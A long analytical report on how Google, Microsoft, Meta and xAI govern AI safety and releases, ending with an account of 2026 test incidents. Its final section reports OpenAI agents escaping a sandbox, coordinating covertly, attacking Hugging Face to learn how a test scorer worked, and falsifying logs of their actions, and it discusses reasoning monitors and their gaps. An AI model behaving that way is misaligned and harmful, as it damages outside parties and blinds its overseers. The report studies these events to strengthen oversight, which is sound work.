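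In April 2026 Google also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. One concerns weapons, and the other concerns a model that can discover details of its own situation and get round basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. The previous version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), included this level only as an illustration, with no rule for accepting the risk. Google now has to reassess such a model periodically, including its use inside the company. However, Google has removed a more advanced stage described in the 2025 version, at which a model could escape notice even while Google monitored its reasoning.

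### A Gemini model on its way to release

When Google DeepMind finishes a round of training, its staff compare the new version with the last one they fully assessed. A new frontier model needs a full assessment before its first release outside the company. A later version needs one only if its abilities have grown materially and Google believes the growth could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. A feature added late that lets the model run code would count as material growth, but someone would still have to judge whether it could undermine those reasons.

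The assessment relies on early warning evaluations, which test for specific dangerous abilities. Google sets an alert threshold a little below each critical level because the model may improve before the next assessment. In an invented example, the critical level for cyberattacks corresponds to a test score of 80, the alert threshold is 70, and Gemini gains 10 points between assessments. A model that scores 69 sets off no alert, but it reaches only 79 by the next assessment. If it gained 15 points instead, it would reach 84 and pass the critical level before Google tested it again. Google may respond to faster progress by testing more often or changing the threshold.

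Google can also change an alert threshold after a model has crossed it, if the risk seems acceptable and the model still seems far from the critical level. This is sensible when the original threshold was too cautious. But the temptation to change a threshold is greatest just after a model has crossed it, and the framework doesn't require anyone outside the assessment to agree to the change.

If the model reaches a critical level, staff add safeguards and write a safety case, a checkable argument that the severe risk is now acceptably low. They may consider how well the safeguards work, how many people will get the model, and what other public models can do. If a competitor's model is equally dangerous and less protected, Google can conclude that its own release adds little risk. OpenAI and Anthropic attach extra conditions to this reasoning about competitors, while Google treats it as an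 ordinary factor that needs no further approval.

Google doesn't require its safeguards against misuse when employees use a model internally, because it thinks background checks and access limits are enough. For the research thresholds and the threshold on evading oversight, it also reviews "high-risk" internal uses, such as automating AI research or building security systems. The 2025 version of its framework covered "large scale" internal use instead. The new wording is better, because a few agents with access to security systems could do more damage than thousands that summarise documents. But it is unclear whether Google would count a research experiment, like the one behind the Hugging Face attack, as a deployment.

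### Who decides at Google

Under the framework, a model that has reached a threshold can be released to the public only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. Google DeepMind doesn't identify this function. The governance section, new in version 3.1, is a single paragraph. It states that Google has allocated responsibilities "across all levels of the organization" but names no particular body. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary, considers the update an improvement overall but calls this section thin, and objects that the framework still depends on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

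The clearest grant of authority in Google's other documents is in its *Progress Report* (2026), which states that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum "approves model releases". Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) instead described the Responsibility and Safety Council as Google DeepMind's governance body. It stated that the council's decisions "inform releases", which could mean that the council decides on releases or that it advises whoever does. The 2026 account of Google's governance forums does not mention the council. The forum may have replaced it, or the council may still review models earlier in their development.

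| Body | Documented role | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| Launch Review forum (Google DeepMind) | Reviews and approves model launches | Decides |
| "Appropriate governance function" | Judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable | Decides, but Google doesn't identify it |
| Responsibility and Safety Council (Google DeepMind) | Reviews early assessments and later test data | Unclear |
| Central expert reviews and product launch forums | Review products that use the models | Unclear |
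| Security teams | Test systems, review security plans, advise product teams, respond to threats | Mostly advise |
| AGI Futures Council | Makes recommendations on long-term risks and opportunities | Advises |

The AGI (artificial general intelligence) Futures Council has the most senior members, drawn from Google's top management and the board of its parent company, Alphabet. It can alert directors to a danger, but its documented role is to make recommendations, and it deals more with long-term questions than with upcoming launches.

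The body with the clearest authority therefore belongs to the laboratory that builds the models. That doesn't make its reviews weak, but its members may well work with the researchers whose models they judge. According to Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's general counsel, Tom Lue, was also its head of governance in February 2025. A lawyer has less reason than a research director to want a particular model released. But a general counsel's client is the company, and the risks the framework covers fall mostly on people outside it.

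Google's security organisation is further from the laboratory. Its central teams served the whole company long before Gemini existed, and they would still have work if Google cancelled the next model. An AI Red Team simulates attackers, and a detection and response team, which includes specialists in insider threats, monitors Google's systems day and night. A separate group that looks for harmful content ran more than 350 exercises in 2025. These teams are well placed to find problems, but their documented job is to test, advise and respond, so someone else has to act on their findings before a launch.

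Google calls its combination of governance forums and technical safeguards a "multi-layered" approach. The Chrome agent, which carries out tasks on websites for a user, has several technical safeguards. One AI model scans pages for hidden malicious instructions, and another, the User Alignment Critic, can veto the agent's actions. Other controls limit which data the agent can reach and require the user's confirmation for payments. Google describes the critic as an independent reviewer. It is separate from the agent, but a trick that works on one Google model might also work on another. Requiring the user's confirmation doesn't have that weakness.

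### The missing report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

In late March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model yet, without a model card. A model card is the developer's description of a model's limits and safety tests, so outsiders couldn't check what Google had tested before release. According to Fortune (2025), critics said the omission broke promises Google had made to the US government in July 2023 and at an international summit in 2024.

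Google's published practice explains much of the delay. Google treated 2.5 Pro as a preview at first, and its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated on 9 May, promised a detailed technical report, but only after the 2.5 series became generally available. Google took the same approach to an earlier model, Gemini 2.0 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a list of every card, has none for that model, and a footnote explains that Google released it only as an experiment.

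This makes some sense, because a long report on a model that changes every few weeks soon goes out of date. But someone who wants help with a cyberattack can use a preview as easily as a finished product. Google largely accepts this point in its current framework, which requires a full assessment of a new frontier model before its first external release, except for low-risk releases such as those to a small number of trusted testers. A public preview of such a model would not qualify for the exception, so Google should have the results by the day of release and could publish at least a summary. The episode is evidence of poor disclosure, but not evidence that Google skipped the tests.

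Google did better with its next generation, launching Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 together with Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). The report covers weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and manipulation, and takes an exploratory approach to misalignment. Google says the report also explains why the company considered the model safe to deploy. The UK's AI Security Institute had early access to the model, and outside evaluators, including Apollo Research, made their own assessments.

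Google hasn't turned this improvement into a rule. The current framework sets no deadline for publishing a model's results, and it says Google will "aim to" inform governments if a model has reached a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. In July 2026 the Gemini 3 Pro report was still the only one listed on Google DeepMind's frontier safety page, although Google had since published model cards for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash. The framework may not have required new assessments of those models. The card for Gemini 4 Argon, the first of a new generation, is listed with the date 13 October 2026, but that may be the date of an update rather than of first publication, so it doesn't show whether customers got the model before the card.

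### Microsoft's central office and its framework

Microsoft builds some models itself and sells products that run on other companies' models, notably OpenAI's. It therefore needs rules for both. It can retrain its own models if they behave badly, but it can usually only restrict, filter or stop selling the models it has bought access to.

Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, led by Chief Responsible AI Officer Natasha Crampton, sets policy centrally. It does this mainly through the Responsible AI Standard, a set of company-wide rules that staff in the product groups help to apply. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes a revised Standard with separate chapters for developing and deploying AI, and extra safeguards for particular scenarios. SecurityBrief US reports that some of the strictest measures apply to systems with significant cyber uses, and that Microsoft trained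 nearly 20,000 engineers, policymakers and customers in responsible AI over the past year.

A central office can't examine every feature, so it needs product teams to recognise the unusual cases. Microsoft gives them a list of "sensitive uses". According to Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, these include systems that could deny someone a consequential service such as housing or employment, and systems that create a significant risk of physical or psychological harm. A project that matches the list may need guidance, escalation or extra controls. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes a Sensitive Uses and Emerging Technologies team, which gives early guidance on risks too new to be on any list and helps turn what it learns into new internal policy.

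OpenAI lacked that last step when it released its sycophantic GPT-4o update. Microsoft has a technical counterpart, RAMPART, which turns findings from simulated attacks into tests that engineers can repeat, though those tests still have to reach every team that needs them.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is unrelated to the OpenAI document of the same name, covers the most severe risks. The first version, in February 2025, covered weapons, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy. Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* describes advanced autonomy as the ability to complete expert-level tasks, including AI research, without help. The 2026 version adds loss of control and harmful manipulation. Microsoft watches for leading indicators that a model is approaching a dangerous ability, then assesses the model more deeply.

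When Microsoft introduced the framework, it gave the final decision on deployment to the executive officers responsible for its AI governance programme, or their delegates. These executives are the closest to risk owners, though Microsoft identified them by their job and did not assign each danger to a named person. It also subjected the framework to internal audit and board oversight. Internal auditors could, for instance, compare the models on sale with the recorded approvals, which would have helped in the India case.

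Microsoft also works with outsiders on testing methods. Its *2026 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes an alliance with 18 universities that looks for weaknesses in AI systems, and its *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) describes joint research with government institutes in the United States, Britain, Australia and Singapore. This work improves the tools for judging a release but gives outsiders no say in the decision.

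### The two companies compared

Both companies have a written process. Google's framework describes in detail how staff should test a model, but contains almost nothing about who uses the results. Microsoft's was more specific on that point from the start, as it at least indicated what kind of executive would sign.

Neither company clearly has one unit that sees everything. At Google, DeepMind sees the models, central reviewers see the products, and the AGI Futures Council has a broad but distant view. Microsoft's central office comes closer because it writes rules for both developers and product teams, but what it knows about a new risk still depends on what the product groups bring to it.

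Microsoft's arrangement looks more independent on paper than Google's. The executives who make the decisions are responsible for governance, and auditors from outside the programme can check their work. But those executives work for the same company as the product heads and ultimately report to the same chief executive, and Schuett's doubts about internal audit at big technology companies apply here too. Google's framework doesn't mention auditors, though the company probably has many.

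Google and Microsoft both have several safeguards. Google controls the model, the data centres and often the product, so it can add protection at every level, but shared tools or staff could give those protections a common weakness. When Microsoft sells an OpenAI model, the two companies' safeguards apply one after the other. These are less likely to fail for the same reason because different people built them, but each company may assume that the other has dealt with a problem.

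### A new risk, followed upwards

An engineer working on a browser agent might notice that it sometimes leaves notes for itself while filling in forms on public websites, and that other people's agents read those notes as instructions. Even if nobody had been hurt, the behaviour could spread from one agent to the next without an attacker.

At Google, the engineer's own team can first limit where the agent writes. The AI Red Team can try to reproduce the problem, and the product's launch forum can consider it before the next release. These steps all fall within documented roles and could happen quickly.

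The harder question is whether the fault lies in Chrome or in Gemini. If it lies in Gemini, every product that uses the model may need a fix, and Google DeepMind has to know. Under its framework, staff can use reports from after a launch to revise a risk assessment, and material changes to a safety case go back to the "appropriate governance function". But if Gemini hasn't reached a threshold, there would be no safety case to revise. The behaviour also doesn't fit neatly under cyberattacks, since no one is attacking, or under evading oversight, since the agent isn't hiding. Google says it continues to look for new kinds of severe risk, but doesn't say who would propose this one. The documented process doesn't fully connect the product forum to the laboratory. Google may have a good internal procedure that does, but outsiders can't see whether the Chrome team could make Google DeepMind re-examine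 the model, or whether the Launch Review forum would hear of the problem before approving the next launch.

At Microsoft, it is clearer where the engineer should go first. The behaviour may not match a listed sensitive use, but the Sensitive Uses and Emerging Technologies team exists partly to handle such cases. It can advise the product group, and its findings can lead to a new rule for every team that builds agents. A problem that suggests a loss of control could also prompt a deeper assessment under the Frontier Governance Framework, and the responsible executives would decide whether to deploy.

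Outsiders can't tell how far the team's early guidance binds a product group that wants to ship on schedule. If the agent runs on an OpenAI model, Microsoft's executives can take the product off sale, but only OpenAI can retrain the model. The two companies' joint Deployment Safety Board was once the obvious place to raise the problem, but OpenAI has since reorganised its safety work, so outsiders can't rely on old descriptions of the board to tell who would decide now.

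## Meta and xAI, where product and engineering teams carry more of the safety work

Microsoft's central office writes AI rules for teams across the company. Meta also had a central group of specialists, its Responsible AI team, until November 2023, when it broke up the team and moved most of its members into the group that builds generative AI products. Meta said they would continue to work on responsible AI there. Working alongside engineers gave them a better chance of spotting problems early, which is the main argument for distributed safety work, but their new managers were responsible for shipping products.

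xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, has gone further in the same direction. Its founder, Elon Musk, publicly rejects the idea of a separate safety department.

### Meta's questionnaire

Meta reviews changes to its apps for risks to users' privacy, harm to children, and the spread of violent or false content. Privacy reviews have been compulsory since Meta's 2012 agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission. Until 2025, people did nearly all of this work, and a new feature could not reach billions of users without their approval. In May of that year, NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (2025) reported, citing internal documents, that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments.

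Under the new procedure, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project. In most cases an AI system immediately returns a list of risks and requirements, and the team confirms that it has met the requirements before it launches. Human reviewers still look at some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but the product team decides whether to ask them.

Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy officer for product, told staff that the change would simplify decisions and empower product teams. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing them. But NPR's documents showed that Meta was also considering automated reviews for AI safety and for risks to young people, which few would call low-risk.

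Rob Sherman, a privacy executive at Meta, insisted afterwards that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta", according to *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. He confirmed that teams fill in a questionnaire and get an instant answer. His claim could be true if the AI system only matches a team's responses to rules that people wrote. But the outcome then depends heavily on those responses, which come from the team that wants to launch.

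Zvika Krieger, who was Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, objected on similar grounds. He told NPR that most product managers are not privacy experts and that Meta judges them partly on how quickly they launch products. He said some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks. A current employee close to the reviews called the change "fairly irresponsible". A former employee doubted that it would even help Meta, because outsiders regularly find problems in its new products that the company should have taken more seriously. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade on public policy at Facebook, was more sympathetic. She argued that people can only do so much in a given time, so a company that wants both speed and quality needs more automation, with people checking it.

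For most launches, Meta's audits are now the main check by anyone outside the product team. As an invented example, suppose the automated system handles 900 projects, ten of which carry a serious risk the team failed to mention. If auditors re-examine a random 5% of the decisions, they would find on average 0.5 of those ten. Random audits are therefore likely to miss a rare bad launch, though they are good at catching a mistake the system makes repeatedly.

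*Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, by the American privacy group EPIC, argues that AI can't judge such risks accurately, because that takes several kinds of expertise and knowledge of who will use the product. EPIC also points to Meta's chatbots, which held sexual conversations with minors until press reports led the company to change its rules. This example is weaker evidence against automation than it seems, because if the rules were bad, a human reviewer who applied them faithfully would have approved the same chatbots.

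### A more central process for frontier models

Meta uses a much more centralised procedure for its most capable models. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced an earlier framework in April 2026, covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. In threat-modelling workshops, Meta staff and, where relevant, outside experts choose an outcome to prevent, describe scenarios that could lead to it, and then list the abilities a model would need to contribute. In one scenario, an AI system finds and exploits flaws in popular software that a team of human experts would need at least a month to find. In another, it runs scams on a huge scale, choosing the victims, winning their trust and moving the money.

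Staff test a model against these scenarios, usually without its safeguards. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk then rate it "moderate or lower", "high" or "critical". Meta rates a model high if deploying it could substantially contribute to one of the scenarios, and deploys such a model only with safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. A critical rating also restricts development. Meta promises to protect a critical model from theft only as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable".

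Meta also publishes a report on each frontier release, and it lists a new tool for running code as a change that may require another report. But Meta requires one only if the tool materially increases dangerous abilities, and the engineers might judge that it doesn't.

After the safeguards are in place, the two officials can approve the model, ask for more tests or require more protection. This is much clearer than Google's "appropriate governance function", although one passage of the framework allows either official to approve a release, while another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval.

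The Director works under the Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, whose organisation develops the models (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, 2026). The risk process is therefore centralised but not independent of model development. Meta is also developing a system for employees to report breaches of the framework. Every report will ultimately reach an internal governance team, the Director and Wang, so Wang would receive complaints about himself. Anthropic instead sends complaints about its Responsible Scaling Officer to a board member.

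Meta calls its arrangement a "Lines of Defense" model, which resembles the three lines model. Its internal governance team periodically reviews risk management, and the board oversees compliance. Meta also relies on a mandatory risk review for every launch. If this is the review NPR described, it consists largely of a questionnaire.

Meta published the framework together with a new model, Muse Spark, and judged the model's remaining risk acceptable in its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*. In July, three months later, Meta disclosed in its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) that the updated model had reached the framework's high threshold before safeguards, though not for loss of control. Meta released the model after concluding that several layers of protection had reduced the risk enough. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) lists Meta's usual layers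 as filtered training data, safety training, product controls and automated monitoring of live traffic. Teams inside Meta wrote the July report, so the company that built the model also judged whether its protections were good enough.

### The Muse delay

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote on 15 September 2026 that the company had delayed Muse by several months to work on safety and security. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) calls Muse a model, but Muse Spark had been public since April. The Muse that Meta launched a week before the post is a personal agent that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user.

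According to Axios, a separate system called Sentinel controls what Muse can reach. When Muse proposes an action, Sentinel allows it, blocks it or asks the user for approval. Meta tried to limit these requests because people who have to approve everything start approving without thinking. Some of the months of delay presumably went into this work.

If Zuckerberg's account is right, Meta held back an important product without any rule that clearly required it, much as Anthropic and OpenAI did with theirs. But his post contains no test results, doesn't identify who ordered the delay, and gives no original launch date. Products are often late for several reasons at once, and safety is the most flattering one to mention afterwards. Meta had another reason for caution in August, when it reported unexpected behaviour by an AI agent during a security test, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta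 becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit…*

Zuckerberg argued more broadly that companies don't need to agree on a slowdown because they already have good reasons to be careful. In his view, users will abandon agents that don't do what they want, and a company whose model causes harm faces legal liability. User preference is a weak safeguard in the cases that matter most here. OpenAI's users preferred the flattering version of GPT-4o in tests, and in early 2026 many of Grok's users wanted pictures that harmed somebody else. Of these two incentives, only liability protects people who aren't customers, and it usually takes effect after the harm has happened.

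### Risk owners at xAI

xAI missed its own deadline for a final safety framework in spring 2025, according to Dataconomy's *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline* (2025). It published a *Risk Management Framework* on 20 August. In that document, xAI (2025) covered malicious use and loss of control, and said that it designates risk owners who are responsible for "proactively mitigating identified risks". It didn't identify them, even by job title, or say who approves a release.

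xAI's framework set two numerical conditions for deployment. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 forbidden questions about biology and chemistry. It also had to lie less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure. The commentary *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* calls the thresholds "near-meaningless" and criticises xAI for not saying whether it had met the one on forbidden questions.

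xAI failed to meet even these conditions when it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, soon after publishing them, as Drew reported from company documents in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*. The model apparently violated the condition on lying. xAI seems to have considered coding agents exempt, but the commentary points out that the framework contains no such exemption. The breach may not have been dangerous, but xAI could easily have avoided it by writing the exemption into the policy, which suggests that nobody at the company was checking releases against the document.

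xAI revised the framework in December 2025 to comply with California's SB 53 (xAI, 2025). The risk owners now also had to watch for incidents and periodically audit whether staff followed the framework. The three lines model assigns managing risks and auditing to different people, but xAI gave both jobs to the risk owners.

The version of 30 June 2026 no longer mentions those audits. It is stricter in some ways, because xAI (2026) now promises a full risk assessment at least once a year, makes evaluations a precondition for public release and adds harmful manipulation to the list of dangers. But xAI has dropped both numerical conditions and will now release a model only if its risks "are determined to be acceptable", without specifying in the short governance section who determines this. The company still has risk owners but still doesn't identify them.

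### "Everyone's job is safety"

xAI doesn't publish the size of its safety staff, so outsiders mostly know about the people who left. Norman Mu led work on post-training and reasoning safety, including xAI's first framework and its first model cards. He left in the winter of 2025–26, as did Vincent Stark, the head of product safety. Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who led both research and safety, announced his departure in February 2026, according to Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026). By then six of the twelve founders had gone.

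One former employee told The Verge that safety was a "dead org" at xAI, according to Futurism's *Safety Last*. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* adds the claim that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship and deliberately pushed for a less restricted model. Many outlets repeated these remarks, which all seem to come from two unnamed former employees who might be bitter or might have known only part of the company.

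Musk attributed some of the departures to a reorganisation meant to improve "speed of execution". He responded to the criticism by writing that "everyone's job is safety", according to CryptoRank, a cryptocurrency news site. He said Tesla and SpaceX make safe products without a separate safety team, and described such teams as powerless and meant to calm outsiders.

Musk has a point that a safety team may do little except reassure people if it can't delay a release, but that is an argument for giving the team more power. His comparison of xAI with Tesla and SpaceX is also poor. Outside organisations crash-test Tesla's cars, and SpaceX needs a federal licence to launch a rocket, whereas xAI could change Grok without anyone's permission. SpaceX has also had a vice-president responsible for flight reliability, which is a safety job.

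In a lawsuit, former xAI engineer Devin Kim alleges that he repeatedly told his supervisors the company was neglecting safety in Grok's development. He says xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety problems to its leaders, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). If his account is true, xAI dismissed him within weeks of publishing a framework that promised protection from retaliation to employees who reported breaches.

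### The Grok failures

Grok answers questions publicly on X, the social network that xAI acquired in 2025, so millions of people could see its failures.

| When | What Grok did | Explanation from xAI or Musk | Time to correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts | Someone changed its instructions without permission and got round the code review | About a day |
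| July 2025 | Praised Hitler and made antisemitic remarks | An update to the software around the model revived old instructions and made Grok echo extremist posts | 16 hours |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Edited photographs of real people to undress them | Musk said that Grok made images only when users asked, and that unexpected results could come from attempts to trick it | More than two weeks |

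In May, someone bypassed xAI's review process. The company then promised that employees could no longer change Grok's instructions without approval, published the instructions, and set up round-the-clock monitoring. These were sensible measures, but the next failure, less than two months later in July, came from a change to code outside the model rather than to the instructions. Tests of the model alone could have missed it, so xAI needed to test the complete system that people would use after every update.

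xAI nevertheless launched Grok 4 a day after the July failure, without the kind of safety report that competitors publish. Fortune (2025) covered the omission a week later. Members of a congressional task force on antisemitism asked the company what safety tests it completes before updating Grok. Their letter, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), requested answers by 11 August. The framework that xAI published nine days after that date doesn't mention hate speech.

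The image scandal was much worse. Users asked Grok to undress people in photographs, and it did. The TechCrunch article *Is safety is 'dead' at xAI?* puts the total at more than a million sexualised images, including some of real women and minors. On 9 January 2026, X restricted the function to paying subscribers, which left the abuse available to anyone who paid. It announced stronger blocks on 14 January.

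xAI can't plausibly say that the problem took it by surprise. In May 2025, more than seven months earlier, Dataconomy had mentioned in passing that Grok would undress photographs of women when asked. No release review is known to have considered this abuse before the wave began. xAI's framework would not have required one, because it covered mass violence, weapons, major cyberattacks and loss of control. The company could have followed every line of it and still released the function.

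California's attorney general opened an investigation and sent xAI a cease-and-desist demand, and Arizona's attorney general also announced an investigation, according to Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation. British and EU regulators opened formal inquiries in January, and Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Notice & Comment also observed that US federal agencies continued to use Grok while the states investigated.

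### Distribution, staffing or commitment

Grok's failures are limited evidence against leaving safety to engineers, because xAI had other weaknesses. Its safety staff appears to have been small, and its founder apparently wanted fewer restrictions. Either could have caused the same failures even under a central safety unit.

The image scandal is the clearest example. Grok was posting the pictures in public, so xAI did not need a central unit to find a problem hidden between teams. xAI had also written in its framework that it watches Grok's activity on X so that it can respond rapidly, and in July it had switched off the antisemitic replies in less than a day. The slow response in January therefore suggests that xAI lacked the will to withdraw a popular function, or that nobody had the authority to do so. A central unit would have helped if it could have switched the function off against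 Musk's wishes, which is unlikely in a company he controls.

The July failure fits thin staffing better, since a few more engineers testing complete systems might have caught it without any change in reporting lines. The May failure fits neither explanation well, because xAI had a review but needed a technical control to stop people from bypassing it.

Internal records could test these guesses. If nobody at xAI noticed that Grok would undress people in images, the problem was how the company divided the work or how few people did it. If someone noticed but had too many other problems to deal with, the company was short of staff. If someone warned the leadership and the leadership chose to go ahead, the problem was weak commitment, and a different organisational structure would have changed little. Kim's lawsuit might make some of these records public.

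Meta offers a better test of distribution itself, because it changed its product reviews for some users more than for others. According to NPR, decisions about products and user data in the European Union were to stay with Meta's Irish headquarters, so the change could affect European users less. The leadership was the same everywhere. Suppose that serious problems per thousand launches rose from 4 to 7 outside the EU after the change, and from 4 to 5 inside it. Something affecting the whole company would then probably explain one of the three extra problems outside the EU, and the new reviews the other two:

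(7 − 4) − (5 − 4) = 2.

These figures are invented too. The comparison would be imperfect because European law also became stricter during this period and Meta sometimes launches features later in Europe. It would still be better evidence about distributed safety work than Grok's failures are, but only Meta has the numbers needed to make it.

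## The 2026 test incidents at four developers

Whole companies are harder to compare than Meta's two ways of reviewing products, because they rarely have the same problem at the same time. In 2026, however, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had similar problems when their models reached real outside systems during tests. The four companies organise their safety work quite differently.

A developer can measure how well a model attacks computers by giving it a practice target inside a sandbox, an isolated set of virtual machines. The developer often switches off some of the released product's safeguards, which gives a better measurement. But this also removes several layers of protection while the developer knows little about the model, so safety depends mostly on the sandbox.

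### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must turn a given software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and offline. But about 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages on a service inside OpenAI's network, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two METR researchers and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

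Many of these agents had impossible tasks. They were looking for a general way to fool the test's automatic scorer, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI later checked its records and found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was far more likely than any other to come up there:

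(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47 times.

ExploitGym's creators say that some of its tasks may be impossible. Removing those tasks is ordinary quality control and is the responsibility of whoever runs the test, so a careful testing team could have made the attack less likely without help from a central safety unit.

### Who knew what

OpenAI's staff received several warnings before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some and failed to act on others, and OpenAI largely agrees. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and its shorter accompanying post.

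| Date | Signal | Who had it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent used a message board and reached the internet against the rules | "An internal team" | The leaders of the July response did not know of the board |
| 27 June | A security tool detected agents probing OpenAI's research network | On-call responders, who traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found the message board | They advised that the run did not need to stop |
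| 5 July | The service carrying the messages had crashed, and agents had gained administrator control of it | Incident responders | They took it offline and rebuilt it, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced an attack by an unidentified AI agent | The public | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual use of credentials inside OpenAI | Incident responders | They began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
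| 20 July | Credentials the agents had collected matched some that Hugging Face had already replaced | Both companies | OpenAI told Hugging Face of the likely connection |

OpenAI made its role public on 21 July. By then Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had meant no harm.

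OpenAI learned that the agents were its own nine days after they ran their first command on a Hugging Face server, and about eight weeks after the sighting in late May. The tool raised the alert that led to this discovery when the agents turned back to OpenAI's own network, not when they attacked Hugging Face. If they had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have had to learn of their origin from Hugging Face, whose investigators had already found the name of one of OpenAI's servers. Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know which model had caused them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

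The May sighting fits the usual argument for a central risk function. One team had seen something that another team needed to know six weeks later, and nobody was responsible for connecting the two teams.

The June alert fits that argument less well. The on-call responders had found the message board, so the right department had the information, but the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about it on 5 and 6 July. A central unit would have had the same problem if it had relied on the same people to decide what to pass on.

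Lack of authority was probably not the main problem in June either. OpenAI writes that the on-call staff "advised" that the run could continue, and doesn't say who would have made the decision. But responders took the whole service offline eight days later and stopped the tests on 19 July, so somebody among them could act when the need seemed clear. More likely, they misjudged what they saw, since an agent probing a network during a test of hacking ability can look like a sign that the test is going well.

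OpenAI's formal risk process had little bearing on the attack. The assessments in its Frontier Governance Framework cover models deployed externally, and internal models only "in some cases", where a model might get round oversight. The model that drove the attack was a research prototype OpenAI never intended to release.

The clean-up better supports the case for letting one unit see everything. On 23 July staff reported that they had shut down every job using that family of research models, but six days later they found another version still running. A complete list of the company's running models would have made the second search unnecessary.

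### A monitor in the wrong place

OpenAI already had a tool that might have caught the agents sooner. It uses AI models to check the written reasoning of other models for signs of misbehaviour. The agents' reasoning contained many such signs. For example, one agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized". OpenAI ran these monitors on many of its training runs and on most internal coding agents, but not on the tests in question. Anthropic's contractor chats had the same kind of gap, in that a working safeguard did not cover everywhere it was needed.

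OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too optimistic, because staff reviewed the incident with monitors they had improved using hindsight from it. An earlier alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and the staff who responded on 27 June had two weeks to act.

Agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found small falsified entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined. OpenAI writes that no attempt it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors ultimately read. Both could be true if the monitors read different records from those METR received. If they read the same records, monitoring is a weaker safeguard than it appears, because an agent that gets past the sandbox might also hide what it did next.

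METR confirmed the scale of the attack but not OpenAI's account of who received which warning. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and agreed to answer seven questions, which did not cover how well the safeguards worked, how OpenAI investigated, or whether its remedies would help. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text, but METR judged that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where it said so. METR also acknowledged that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected some of its editorial decisions, though it stood by its conclusions.

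A reader who commented on the online copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms". The reader wanted the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after an air crash, and suggested that the law should require it for serious incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has asked for something similar. It wants outside researchers to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether a developer's countermeasures would address the cause. It accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Until the July attack is investigated this way, the most useful column in the table above, on who had each signal, relies on OpenAI's own account.

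### Anthropic's three breaches

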